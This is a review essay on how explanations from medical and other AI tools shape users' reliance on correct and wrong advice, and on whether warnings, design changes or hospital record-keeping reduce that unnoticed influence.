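Researchers need some idea of how explanations influence users to ask them better questions about that influence. A physician could probably report that she had noticed a fracture because of a box on the image, but she would find it much harder to recognize that a paragraph's confident wording had persuaded her.

Explanations in general have no consistent effect. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, and its results are mixed for both trust and performance. Explanations raised trust or related attitudes in four studies, lowered them in three and made no difference in three. In three studies, explanations were more likely to reduce clinicians' performance when the AI was wrong. Only five of the 45 studies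 measured attitudes, actions and performance together, so few could have detected a change in behaviour that clinicians did not report.

### A reason that contains no information

One old idea is that people respond to being given a reason, regardless of its content. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested this on people who were about to use a photocopier. When a researcher asked to go first and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the researcher claimed to be in a rush, 94% agreed. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier, 93% agreed. Jarrett (2008) explains in *Mind wide open* that Langer's group concluded people had responded to the form of the excuse without thinking about what it meant.

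Langer and colleagues expected this kind of mindlessness mainly when a request took little effort, though, and diagnosing a patient takes more effort than letting someone go first. In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), compliance depended on the kind of reason the experimenters gave, so people seem to have paid some attention to the content.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to computers. They showed 30 people a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. People reported similar trust after empty and real explanations. But three groups of about ten people are too small to show that two explanations work equally well. Trust ratings also don't show whether people followed the recommendations.

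Later results conflict. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one study in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and another in which they increased trust only if people thought a human had written them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who saw plausible explanations that had little to do with how the AI worked were less likely to follow it than those who saw no explanation. These explanations had content, so this isn't a pure test of empty ones, but it shows that adding a reason can make people less willing to agree.

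The hospital studies give little support to the idea that the mere presence of a reason changes decisions. The nearly uninformative explanation in Nagendran and colleagues' 2023 experiment had no measurable effect on doses. In the nurse-scheduling study, Rollwagen and colleagues likened participants' appreciation of the short explanations to the effect of empty reasons. If they are right, the presence of a reason made people feel better about the advice without making them accept more of it.

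### Marks on an image

A box or heat map could work by directing a physician's search, which would explain why the boxes in the radiograph study helped most with the hernia and the broken rib. If so, marks should help less when there is nothing to search for. In the 2026 dermatology experiment, described below, lay people judged photographs of moles, where the mole is presumably easy to find and the hard part is deciding whether it is dangerous. Their accuracy rose about as much with a heat map (5.5 percentage points) as with the AI's prediction alone (4.8 points). That fits the search account, but lay people may also not have known how to interpret a heat map.

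Marks can also influence people by making the advice look more or less credible. In *Fool Me Once?*, 85 doctors and medical students judged chest radiographs with advice from a real model, and three radiologists rated how correct each explanation was. When the heat map and the advice didn't match in correctness, for example when a sensible map came with a wrong diagnosis, participants were 4.9 points less accurate than with no explanation. A poor explanation could also expose an error. In one case the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung, and participants who saw the poorly rated explanations rejected it more often than those who saw only the advice. Participants were not asked whether they would have looked in the same place without the marks.

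### Text that reads well

Each participant in that study saw 20 radiographs with the AI's advice alone, 20 with a heat map added, 20 with a short text added and 20 with both. The advice was right 70% of the time. Participants agreed with the AI on 67.3% of cases with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% across the other three conditions. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy with text alone was 6.2 percentage points lower than with heat maps alone and 7.3 points lower than with both.

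Participants rated the text as the most useful explanation. They also thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. So they noticed and liked the text, but apparently did not realize that it made them worse at catching errors.

It is less clear what about the text misled them. Participants who saw the same kind of text with a heat map did better on wrong advice than those who saw only text, so how much fluent writing persuades people depends on what else is on the screen. Perhaps a strange-looking heat map made participants doubt the paragraph beside it.

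*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports a much larger test. In one of its two experiments, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's help added to accuracy in each condition.

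| | Prediction alone | Heat map | Similar images | Language-model text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| All photographs | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

Text explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, text did significantly more harm than the prediction alone (p = 0.035), but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between types of explanation.

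Compared with the prediction alone, text explanations raised lay users' accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. They therefore give lay users more correct answers overall if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, but that threshold counts a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm. Across all four groups, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Most of the gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points, which implies a gain of only about one point for melanomas.

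The best evidence that lay people responded to the writing itself comes from explanations dermatologists had rated inaccurate or uninformative. When the AI was right, low-quality text still gave an advantage of 11.7 points over low-quality heat maps and 9.2 over low-quality similar images. The text could sound just as reasonable when the AI was wrong. For example, when the AI called a harmless but unusual mole a melanoma, the text noted that the mole's two halves didn't match. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have given the text a confident tone, so the experiment can't separate the effects of fluency and confidence.

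When the AI was wrong, reading text also made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. This suggests, though only indirectly, that they did not recognise the harm.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), which presented the same information in different formats, complicates this account. The 283 people included in the analysis used grades, family background and debts to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the students. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a text showing which facts had counted most.

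When given text explanations, people with no experience of AI who were right at first switched to the AI's wrong answer 73.3% of the time, and those who were wrong at first switched to its right answer 76.7% of the time. They readily followed the AI, but the text barely helped them tell good advice from bad. People with experience of AI were more selective, switching to wrong answers 36.9% of the time and to right ones 51.1% of the time.

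Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than text did. With bar charts, the group switched to wrong answers 59.0% of the time and to right ones 53.0% of the time. Bar charts contain no fluent prose, so fluent prose cannot be the only thing that persuades people. The comparison with no explanation is less reliable, because the researchers tested text and bar charts in a later round with a different AI model. They also reported the difference between right and wrong advice within these groups without testing it statistically.

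Trust ratings may be a poor way to detect these effects, since *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that people reported almost as much trust after misleading explanations as after sound ones.

### Why did text help radiologists but not primary care physicians?

In the other dermatology experiment, 153 primary care physicians each viewed 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, while language-model text raised it by 17.7, the smallest gain among the four types of AI assistance. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account from MIT, reports that physicians did best with the prediction alone. They did on average, but the difference between the prediction-only and language-model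 groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

Wrong advice did not reduce the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues concluded that physicians resist the AI's errors, but physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have few correct diagnoses to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been misled without becoming less accurate. Measuring how often this happened would require counting the physicians who adopted the AI's wrong answer.

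The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students and found a higher share of "deferential" participants among them than among the physicians, meaning people who gave correct answers only when the AI was right. But someone who ignored the AI would also fit this definition if they happened to answer incorrectly in the few cases where its advice was wrong. People who know less are more likely to make these mistakes, so the higher share among students doesn't necessarily mean that they trusted the AI more.

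Text explanations may still have helped physicians. They raised physicians' confidence by about 3.5%, and that confidence correlated much more strongly with accuracy than it did without AI (0.49 compared with 0.08). If the text had only reassured physicians, their confidence should have matched their accuracy less closely.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found a clearer benefit in radiology. Their paper, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, April 2026), reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short case descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as a short output, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points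 more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short output.

| | Dermatology | Radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Primary care physicians | Radiologists |
| Material | A photograph with no patient history | A case description and one or two scans |
| Accuracy of the AI | About 79% in every group | 75% with the short output, 80% with step-by-step reasoning |
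| Origin of the text | A language model justified another model's prediction | The same model produced the diagnosis and the reasoning |
| Text compared with | A prediction and a confidence level | A diagnosis with little or no explanation, averaging 63 words |
| Effect of the text on accuracy | −8.1 points (95% interval −20.7 to 4.4) | +7.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) |

The two results may not conflict. A true benefit of three points, for example, would be compatible with both intervals.

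Part of the radiologists' gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 got one more diagnosis right out of 20 when asked to reason step by step. If the two formats were otherwise right about the same patients, that extra diagnosis could account for at most five of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning after adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they kept only the patients for whom all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant (94.0% compared with 89.6%). Judging by the percentages, only eight patients remained, and the radiologists got most of those right anyway.

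Step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped radiologists by getting them to follow the AI's correct advice more often. They followed it 91–94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81–90% with the short output. The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors, but their figures don't support this in comparison with the short output. Radiologists followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning. With the short output, they followed it 25.0% of the time when the text beside it was correct and 30.6% when it wasn't.

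Length can't explain the results. The list of five diagnoses averaged 209 words, only slightly more than the step-by-step text at 189, yet when the list's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists chose it 63–80% of the time. The formats were wrong about different numbers of patients, so some of the difference between formats may reflect which patients those were. Spitzer and colleagues think that a list of named options may stop radiologists from considering other diagnoses.

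The content of the text probably matters more. A step-by-step argument about a woman with a mass in one eye linked her long-standing blindness to the tumours in her liver, and a radiologist could check both facts against the case description. The dermatology text described features such as an irregular border, which may be hard to judge from a photograph. It also couldn't show how the prediction was made, because a language model wrote it afterwards to justify another model's prediction.

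An explanation's effect may also depend on what the reader already knows. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against their own knowledge, while less experienced users may treat the explanation itself as evidence. Consistent with this, *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) found that explanations had little effect on lay people's trust when they already knew the disease. But explanations can also help people who lack knowledge. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who couldn't solve a problem themselves performed much better when they saw the AI's reasoning or a summary of it than when they saw only its solution.

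As in the radiograph study, the groups of radiologists gave similar helpfulness ratings but differed in accuracy. This is weak evidence that they were unaware of the difference, for the same reasons as in that study.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

An explanation might also influence people by appearing before they have formed their own view. They may then start from the AI's answer and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring.

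Xu and colleagues tested this by varying when participants saw the AI's help. Half made a diagnosis, saw the help, and then diagnosed again. The other half had the help from the start, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it without the help. The two groups' final diagnoses were equally accurate, among both lay people and physicians.

The order may still have changed how much people relied on the AI. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, though this could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with language-model text. This would fit Xu's suggestion about experts, because a physician who reads the text first has no diagnosis of her own to compare it with. But the 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so a 19-point increase is roughly four people. The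 definition of deference also has the weakness described above.

Anchoring on the AI can help when the AI is accurate. The scoping review includes one study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the recommendation before making their own assessment. People can also anchor on their own answers. In the student-prediction study, participants who spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. That might protect them from wrong advice, but it could also make them reject correct advice. Any design that asks users to commit to an answer first needs to account for both possibilities.

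These experiments changed the timing of the AI's answer and its explanation together, so the answer alone may explain the effect. A physician, for example, may anchor on the word "melanoma" and ignore the paragraph below it. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers would have to show everyone the answer at the same moment and vary only when the explanation appeared. It is also unknown whether participants were aware that the order affected them, because the reported results cover only their accuracy, confidence and deference.

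### Reading in place of checking

Finally, people may read the explanation instead of examining the patient's image or record. Gaze data from the nurse-scheduling study hint at this: participants spent a smaller share of their time looking at the shift plan when the advice came with a reason. In *Fool Me Once?*, participants took 36.0 seconds per case with advice alone and 42.8 seconds with a text explanation, but these totals don't show how much of that time they spent looking at the radiograph.

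Reading an explanation can replace checking the answer only if people read it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which users believed long, plausible explanations without examining them closely. Spillner and colleagues found that many of their participants didn't even read the explanations. As a test, they hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation failed to do so.

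People who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds. This counts against the researchers' first suspicion, that participants weren't taking the task seriously. The quick answers weren't careless guesses, though they may have come from easier cases.

The hidden instruction also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. They probably read more when the AI contradicted them, which is when an explanation could change their minds.

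When the AI agrees with them, people may leave the explanation largely unread, but its presence could still reassure them that they needn't look again. Spillner and colleagues describe something similar in their own use of language models. They often notice that an answer has a source without considering what the source contains.

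## Do warnings or changes in design reduce the unnoticed influence?

Suppose a hospital finds that written explanations lead its physicians to accept more of a tool's wrong advice. It could make them aware of this, for instance with an on-screen warning. Or it could change the design so that they follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, whether or not they learn how the explanations influenced them. The evidence that awareness leads to better decisions is weak. People can recognise an influence and still go along with it, and they can make better decisions without reporting that they understand the tool any better.

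### Recognising an influence without resisting it

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested reasons that draw on facts about the reader's life. They recruited 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market. Each person ranked three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with a chatbot, and ranked them again. The researchers chose companies that could defensibly be ranked in any order. They assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings in advance. It argued for that ranking in the same six stages, with the same evidence, whatever the participant thought.

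For a random half of the participants, the chatbot also tied each argument to their circumstances and values, such as their job, age, income or household. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same and only the framing of the reasons changed, so this was in effect an experiment on explanations. (The researchers separately matched the chatbot's tone to the personality of half the participants, which had no reliable effect on their decisions.)

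With personalised reasons, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. The odds of moving further towards the chatbot's ranking doubled. The average extra movement was equivalent to one in four participants swapping one more pair of neighbouring companies.

Participants noticed that the chatbot was tailoring its advice to them and influencing them. On a seven-point scale, their ratings of tailoring rose from 3.39 to 5.57, and their ratings of influence rose from 4.46 to 5.20. Yet seven ratings of the chatbot, including how trustworthy and intelligent it seemed and whether its ranking was right, did not detectably change. For six of the seven, equivalence tests ruled out a difference of more than 0.4 standard deviations, although the researchers chose that limit after collecting the data. As in the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, asking about influence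 revealed an effect that general ratings missed.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that recognising influence is not the same as resisting it. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't show that recognition is useless. The researchers asked about influence after the final ranking, so some participants may have recognised it only when asked. They also did not randomise who recognised the influence, and participants who recognised it may have changed their rankings less than they would have otherwise. Participants may also have seen nothing to resist, since no ranking was wrong and a person's age can be a good reason to prefer a steadier company.

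Personalising the reasons also didn't affect one measure of the decision, how likely participants said they were to invest in each company. The gap between their ratings of the chatbot's top and bottom choices widened by about 27 points out of a possible 200 with or without personalisation.

### Warning people about the tool

Researchers have tested explicit warnings with AI writing assistants, which suggest text as people type. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant set up to argue for one side. It shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

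Williams-Ceci and colleagues later warned people that such an assistant was biased, but according to Rahman and colleagues, the warnings did not eliminate its effect on users' attitudes. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less influential, even when readers believed the label.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes a mechanism that may explain why warnings fail. The assistant's suggestion catches the writer's attention, and she rewrites it in her own tone and adds her own experiences, so the AI's framing becomes part of her reasoning. The evidence for this account is not strictly causal. If it is correct, a warning makes the writer suspicious of the suggestions, but her opinion now rests on an argument she wrote herself. Something similar may happen to a physician who reads that a mole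 has an irregular border, and then looks and sees one.

Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI gave advice on the first 60 pictures, with systematic errors, and participants then classified 25 more alone. The first of three experiments had 175 students. Those who learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its wrong advice less than those who learned that it was right 80% of the time, and they carried less of its bias into the pictures they classified alone. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in the third, warned participants with AI advice still made more errors than participants with no AI.

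A warning can reduce overreliance simply by making people more reluctant to accept any advice. That did little harm in this experiment, because participants could tell dark cells from light ones without help. It would do more harm where the tool detects things that physicians miss. Suppose a tool is right in 80 cases out of 100, each case has two possible answers, and physicians accept everything the tool suggests. If a warning makes them reject a random tenth of its advice, they avoid two errors and make eight new ones.

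*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes a warning that backfired. Researchers told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, then had ChatGPT try to correct a misconception they held. The warning made ChatGPT less persuasive, so the participants who received it kept more of their mistaken belief.

### Answering before the advice appears

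Diagnostic software could ask physicians to enter their own diagnosis before showing them the tool's. Physicians could then compare the advice with their own answer, and the software could record whether they changed their minds. But in the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, the final answers of people who answered first were no more accurate than those of people who saw the AI's help from the start.

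The stock experiment shows that answering first may give little protection. All 240 participants ranked the companies and wrote down their reasons before the conversation, and their own ranking stayed on the screen beside the chatbot's. Even so, 47.1% changed their ranking, and 26.7% did with no personalisation of any kind. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show how many more would have changed without that step.

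An AI can also use a person's first answer to persuade them. The chatbot received each participant's ranking and reasons, and opened by acknowledging those reasons and raising the main risk of their favourite company. Rahman and colleagues point out that a first answer also identifies the users whose answers could shift the most. A hospital tool that asks for the user's diagnosis would avoid this particular problem if it kept that diagnosis out of the input used to generate the explanation.

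### Other steps that force people to think

Answering first is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, which uses features of an interface to make users think before they accept advice. Other kinds delay the advice or require users to press a button to see it. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that such features could reduce overreliance. Rahman and colleagues report that users in the same study gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

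A more ambitious approach is "evaluative AI", which sets out the evidence for and against each option and leaves the user to weigh it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that such a tool did not improve people's decisions compared with no AI or other types of AI support. People also took significantly longer with it than with no AI or a plain recommendation, although it wasn't the slowest design tested.

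The difference may depend on whether people have the knowledge and information they need to catch an error. A delay helps a physician who would have spotted the error if she had looked for a few seconds longer, but it won't help if she doesn't know enough to judge the advice or if the screen doesn't show the information that would expose the error.

### Explanations that users can check

With a checkable explanation, the user knows where to look and what she should find there if the advice is right. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tested one on 56 medical students and physicians. Each participant checked 24 chest radiographs for fluid around the lungs, with AI advice that was wrong on six of them. Half the participants could press a button to open an "evidence card", which listed a region to inspect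 and the signs to look for, such as a blunted angle at the edge of the lung. The card did not mark the image or show how confident the AI was. The other half saw only the advice.

When the advice was wrong, participants who could open the card looked back and forth between the advice and the radiograph 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for the others. They also looked at the radiograph for longer, 5.1 seconds compared with 4.3. Both differences were smaller when the advice was right, so the extra looking was greatest when it could be most useful. In the simulated intensive-care study, by contrast, Nagendran and colleagues did not detect more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe.

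It is much less certain that the extra looking led to better decisions. Participants rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice with the card and 51.2% without it, so even with the card they accepted more than four in ten wrong suggestions. The difference, about 95 versus 86 rejections out of 168 in each group, is well within chance even before accounting for each person having made six of these decisions. Han and colleagues do not claim an improvement in diagnosis.

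Participants with the card also accepted wrong advice without any recorded check less often, in 31.0% of cases compared with 37.5% for those without it. But opening the card counted as a check, and only one group could do that, so the eye-tracking results are better evidence. They still can't show that being checkable mattered, because any text that mentioned the lower chest might have sent people back to the image. A fairer test would add a third group whose explanation described the same finding without instructions for verifying it. The researchers also didn't record whether participants noticed any change in how they were working.

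### Showing how the tool did on similar cases

A tool could also show users how often it has been right about similar cases. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 people who guessed whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Most of them got advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. A second, simpler model, trained on the AI's mistakes, sorted the Californians into groups with similar characteristics. One group of participants saw the AI's accuracy on similar individuals, such as "82.5%".

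| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI advice alone | 79.0% |
| Advice and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Advice and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Advice, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Participants who saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than those with no AI. However, the researchers recruited the no-AI group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, so the group that saw only the AI's advice is a better comparison. Participants who also saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases scored 2.5 points higher than that group, and those who also saw its confidence scored 3.5 points higher. Judging by the published standard errors, the first gain could easily be due to chance, and the second is borderline. Someone who had followed the AI every time would have scored 80%.

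The pattern of agreement is more informative than the scores. Compared with people who saw only the advice, those who saw either figure were less likely to follow wrong advice when the figure was low. But the researchers had chosen half of the AI's errors so that the figure was misleadingly high, and in those cases people who saw it were more likely to follow the wrong advice. The figures made people more selective about the advice they followed, but not always better at rejecting wrong advice. How much showing a figure helps a hospital depends on how often its tool errs in groups of cases it usually gets right.

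When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw similar-case accuracy followed it slightly less than people who saw its confidence, but the difference was not significant, and both groups did worse than people who saw neither. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), which applies these results to physicians, therefore overstates the benefit when it describes similar-case accuracy as especially valuable in such cases.

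Stating only the AI's overall accuracy raised the odds of following it by about 31%, and by nearly the same amount whether it was right or wrong. This fits Vicente and Matute's finding that telling people an AI is "80% correct" protects them less than telling them it is "20% wrong". A hospital that displays a tool's overall accuracy to be transparent might therefore just increase agreement with the tool.

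Participants' answers about whether they understood and trusted the AI did not differ significantly between the groups. So the figures affected when people followed the AI's advice, but did not detectably change how well they thought they understood it. Nobody asked participants whether they were aware of using the figures, so this is not evidence that they were unaware. Unlike a radiologist, who may wait weeks for feedback or never get it, participants found out after every guess whether they had been right, which must have made it easier to learn when to trust the AI.

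### Leaving the explanation out

If an explanation makes overreliance worse, the simplest remedy is to remove it. The advice itself still influences users, as the 2021 radiograph experiment showed.

Removing explanations may reduce performance less than their designers would expect. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. But an average effect near zero can include both useful explanations, such as a box around an easily missed hernia, and harmful ones. It seems sensible to show advice alone by default and add a type of explanation only if people perform better with it, both when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

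### Showing people afterwards what moved them

A tool could show users how it had influenced them, instead of warning them in advance. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a program called CoTrace that does something like this for work people do with a chatbot. A language model reads the conversation and lists the requirements for the finished work, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. It then judges which earlier messages led to each requirement. The chatbot gets credit for requirements it proposed and for indirect influence, such as when a draft it wrote prompts the user to ask for something new.

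In 638 real conversations, the AI contributed 11–26% of the shaping of goals, depending on the task, but a larger share when the goals were detailed. When ten people saw the analysis of their own conversations, their views of who had contributed what shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale. Some also talked about changing how they wrote their prompts.

This is the largest change in awareness from any of these interventions, but it comes from only ten people, and a changed view isn't necessarily more accurate. People may have accepted the program's verdict, which is itself an AI explanation, because it looked authoritative. Kim and colleagues checked samples by hand and found the program over 90% accurate, but a human reader can only judge whether an influence looks plausible in the transcript, because nobody can observe what the user would have asked for if the AI had written a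 different draft.

A version for physicians could measure influence across many cases instead of guessing about single decisions. The software could hide the box on a random half of a radiologist's cases. After a few hundred cases, it could show her how much more often she agreed with the tool when the box was there, and how often the tool was wrong when she agreed. She would then know the size and direction of the effect, which she can't learn from a general warning. Wang, Goyal and colleagues' study of AI-written review summaries suggests that some users would be surprised. A separate study would need to test whether the feedback makes radiologists better at rejecting wrong advice or only less willing to accept any advice.

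### Time, and designs that people dislike

In practice, extra steps take time, and people may dislike the designs that help them most. A radiologist with a long queue can learn to type anything into the "first diagnosis" box, and a hospital can buy a competitor's tool that doesn't have one. A design that users rate poorly may still protect patients, but it may also go unused.

The burden on users varies a lot between designs, though. Showing a number for similar cases adds almost nothing to read, and participants who saw one rated the AI no differently. In the radiograph study, dividing the number of glances by the glance rate suggests that decisions about wrong advice took about 7.8 seconds with the evidence card and 6.6 without. If every case took that extra 1.2 seconds, 100 cases would take two minutes longer. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time and the uncertain 5.3-point improvement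 is real, avoiding one error would take seven or eight minutes. Many hospitals would accept that to catch a cancer but not to catch a trivial finding. The objection does hold for the tool in the evaluative AI experiment, which took extra time and brought no measurable improvement.

Designers can also reserve the slower steps for cases where they are most likely to matter, such as tasks on which the tool has a poor record. The tool's popularity with users would be a bad way to choose those cases. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of financial advice by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people placed more emotional trust in the AI persona that gave the worse advice.

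### The interventions compared

| Intervention | Effect on decisions | Effect on awareness | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that the tool makes errors | Less following of wrong advice, but more errors than with no AI | Users know the tool can err, not how it affects them | Moderate: three experiments by Vicente and Matute on an artificial task |
| Warning about a biased writing assistant | Attitudes still shifted | Unclear | Limited for this purpose: opinions, not explained advice |
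| Answering first | No clear gain in final accuracy | Leaves a record of the user's own view | Moderate for accuracy, weak for awareness |
| Other cognitive forcing | Less overreliance in 2021, but no gain from evaluative AI | Unknown | Mixed |
| Checkable explanations | More checking of the image, but no clear gain in rejecting wrong advice | Not measured | Weak to moderate: 56 people in the experiment by Han and colleagues |
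| Accuracy on similar cases | Agreement follows the figure, even when it misleads | No detectable change in reported understanding | Moderate: 272 lay people in the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, with feedback after every decision |
| No explanation | Removes the explanation's effect, good or bad, but not the advice's | Nothing to notice except the advice | Fairly good on average, poor for particular types of explanation |
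| Feedback on past influence | Unknown | Large shift in perceived contributions | Very weak: ten people in the study by Kim and colleagues |

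## How can hospitals and regulators account for it in systems already in use?

If a hospital asked its physicians to report problems with a tool's explanations, they would probably report a heat map that highlights the wrong lung. They are much less likely to report that a new style of explanation makes them accept more wrong advice, because the pattern shows up only across many cases whose correct diagnoses are known. Physicians can miss an AI's errors even when they see the outcome right after each decision.

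### Physicians who saw the evidence and missed it

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested 223 people who said they worked as doctors, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each participant imagined treating 60 patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

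The labels gave no useful information. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
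| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

At the end of the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's labels 3.65 out of 5 for reliability on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". A physician's rating had no detectable relation to how strongly the labels affected that physician's treatment decisions. A hospital that surveyed these physicians would have had little sign of a problem.

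The physicians' own decisions also made the error harder to see. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered. Judging by the treatment rates, about 65% of them did, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who looked only at which group was doing better would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, she had to compare treated patients across the two groups, and untreated patients separately, but she saw only about three untreated patients in the "highly sensitive" group. This can't fully explain why physicians believed the labels, because they still believed them in the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often.

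The AI gave no explanations, and no group worked without the labels, so the experiments were only about advice. Vinas and colleagues also accept that following the AI may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. Physicians in a real hospital would know more about the disease, but their feedback would be slower and less complete.

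The literature review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* includes 18 studies in which 64–86% of respondents said that a physician who disagreed with an AI would rely on their own judgement or consult a senior colleague. Either response offers little protection when an explanation makes wrong advice look right, because the physician doesn't disagree with it.

### What to record

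A hospital can instead look for the influence in its records. For each case, the software would log:

- the tool's advice and the exact version of the explanation on the screen
- the physician's first answer, where feasible
- the time between the advice appearing and the final answer
- the final answer
- the confirmed diagnosis, which someone adds later.

The physician's first answer, given before seeing the AI's recommendation, is the hardest to collect. In interviews for *Nothing works without the doctor*, many physicians who had tried an AI system preferred to complete their own assessment before considering its recommendation, but others used the recommendation as a starting point. Typing in a first answer would suit the first group but change how the second group works. It would also add clicks, and *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* lists excessive clicks among the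 workflow problems that are barriers to adoption. A hospital could still estimate the two reliance rates by asking for a first answer in a random tenth of cases.

### Why overall acceptance can mislead

Suppose a hospital changes the style of explanation its AI tool gives and records 1,000 cases with each style. The tool is right in 800 cases with each.

| | Old explanation | New explanation |
|---|---|---|
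| Right advice accepted | 720 of 800 (90%) | 680 of 800 (85%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| All advice accepted | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

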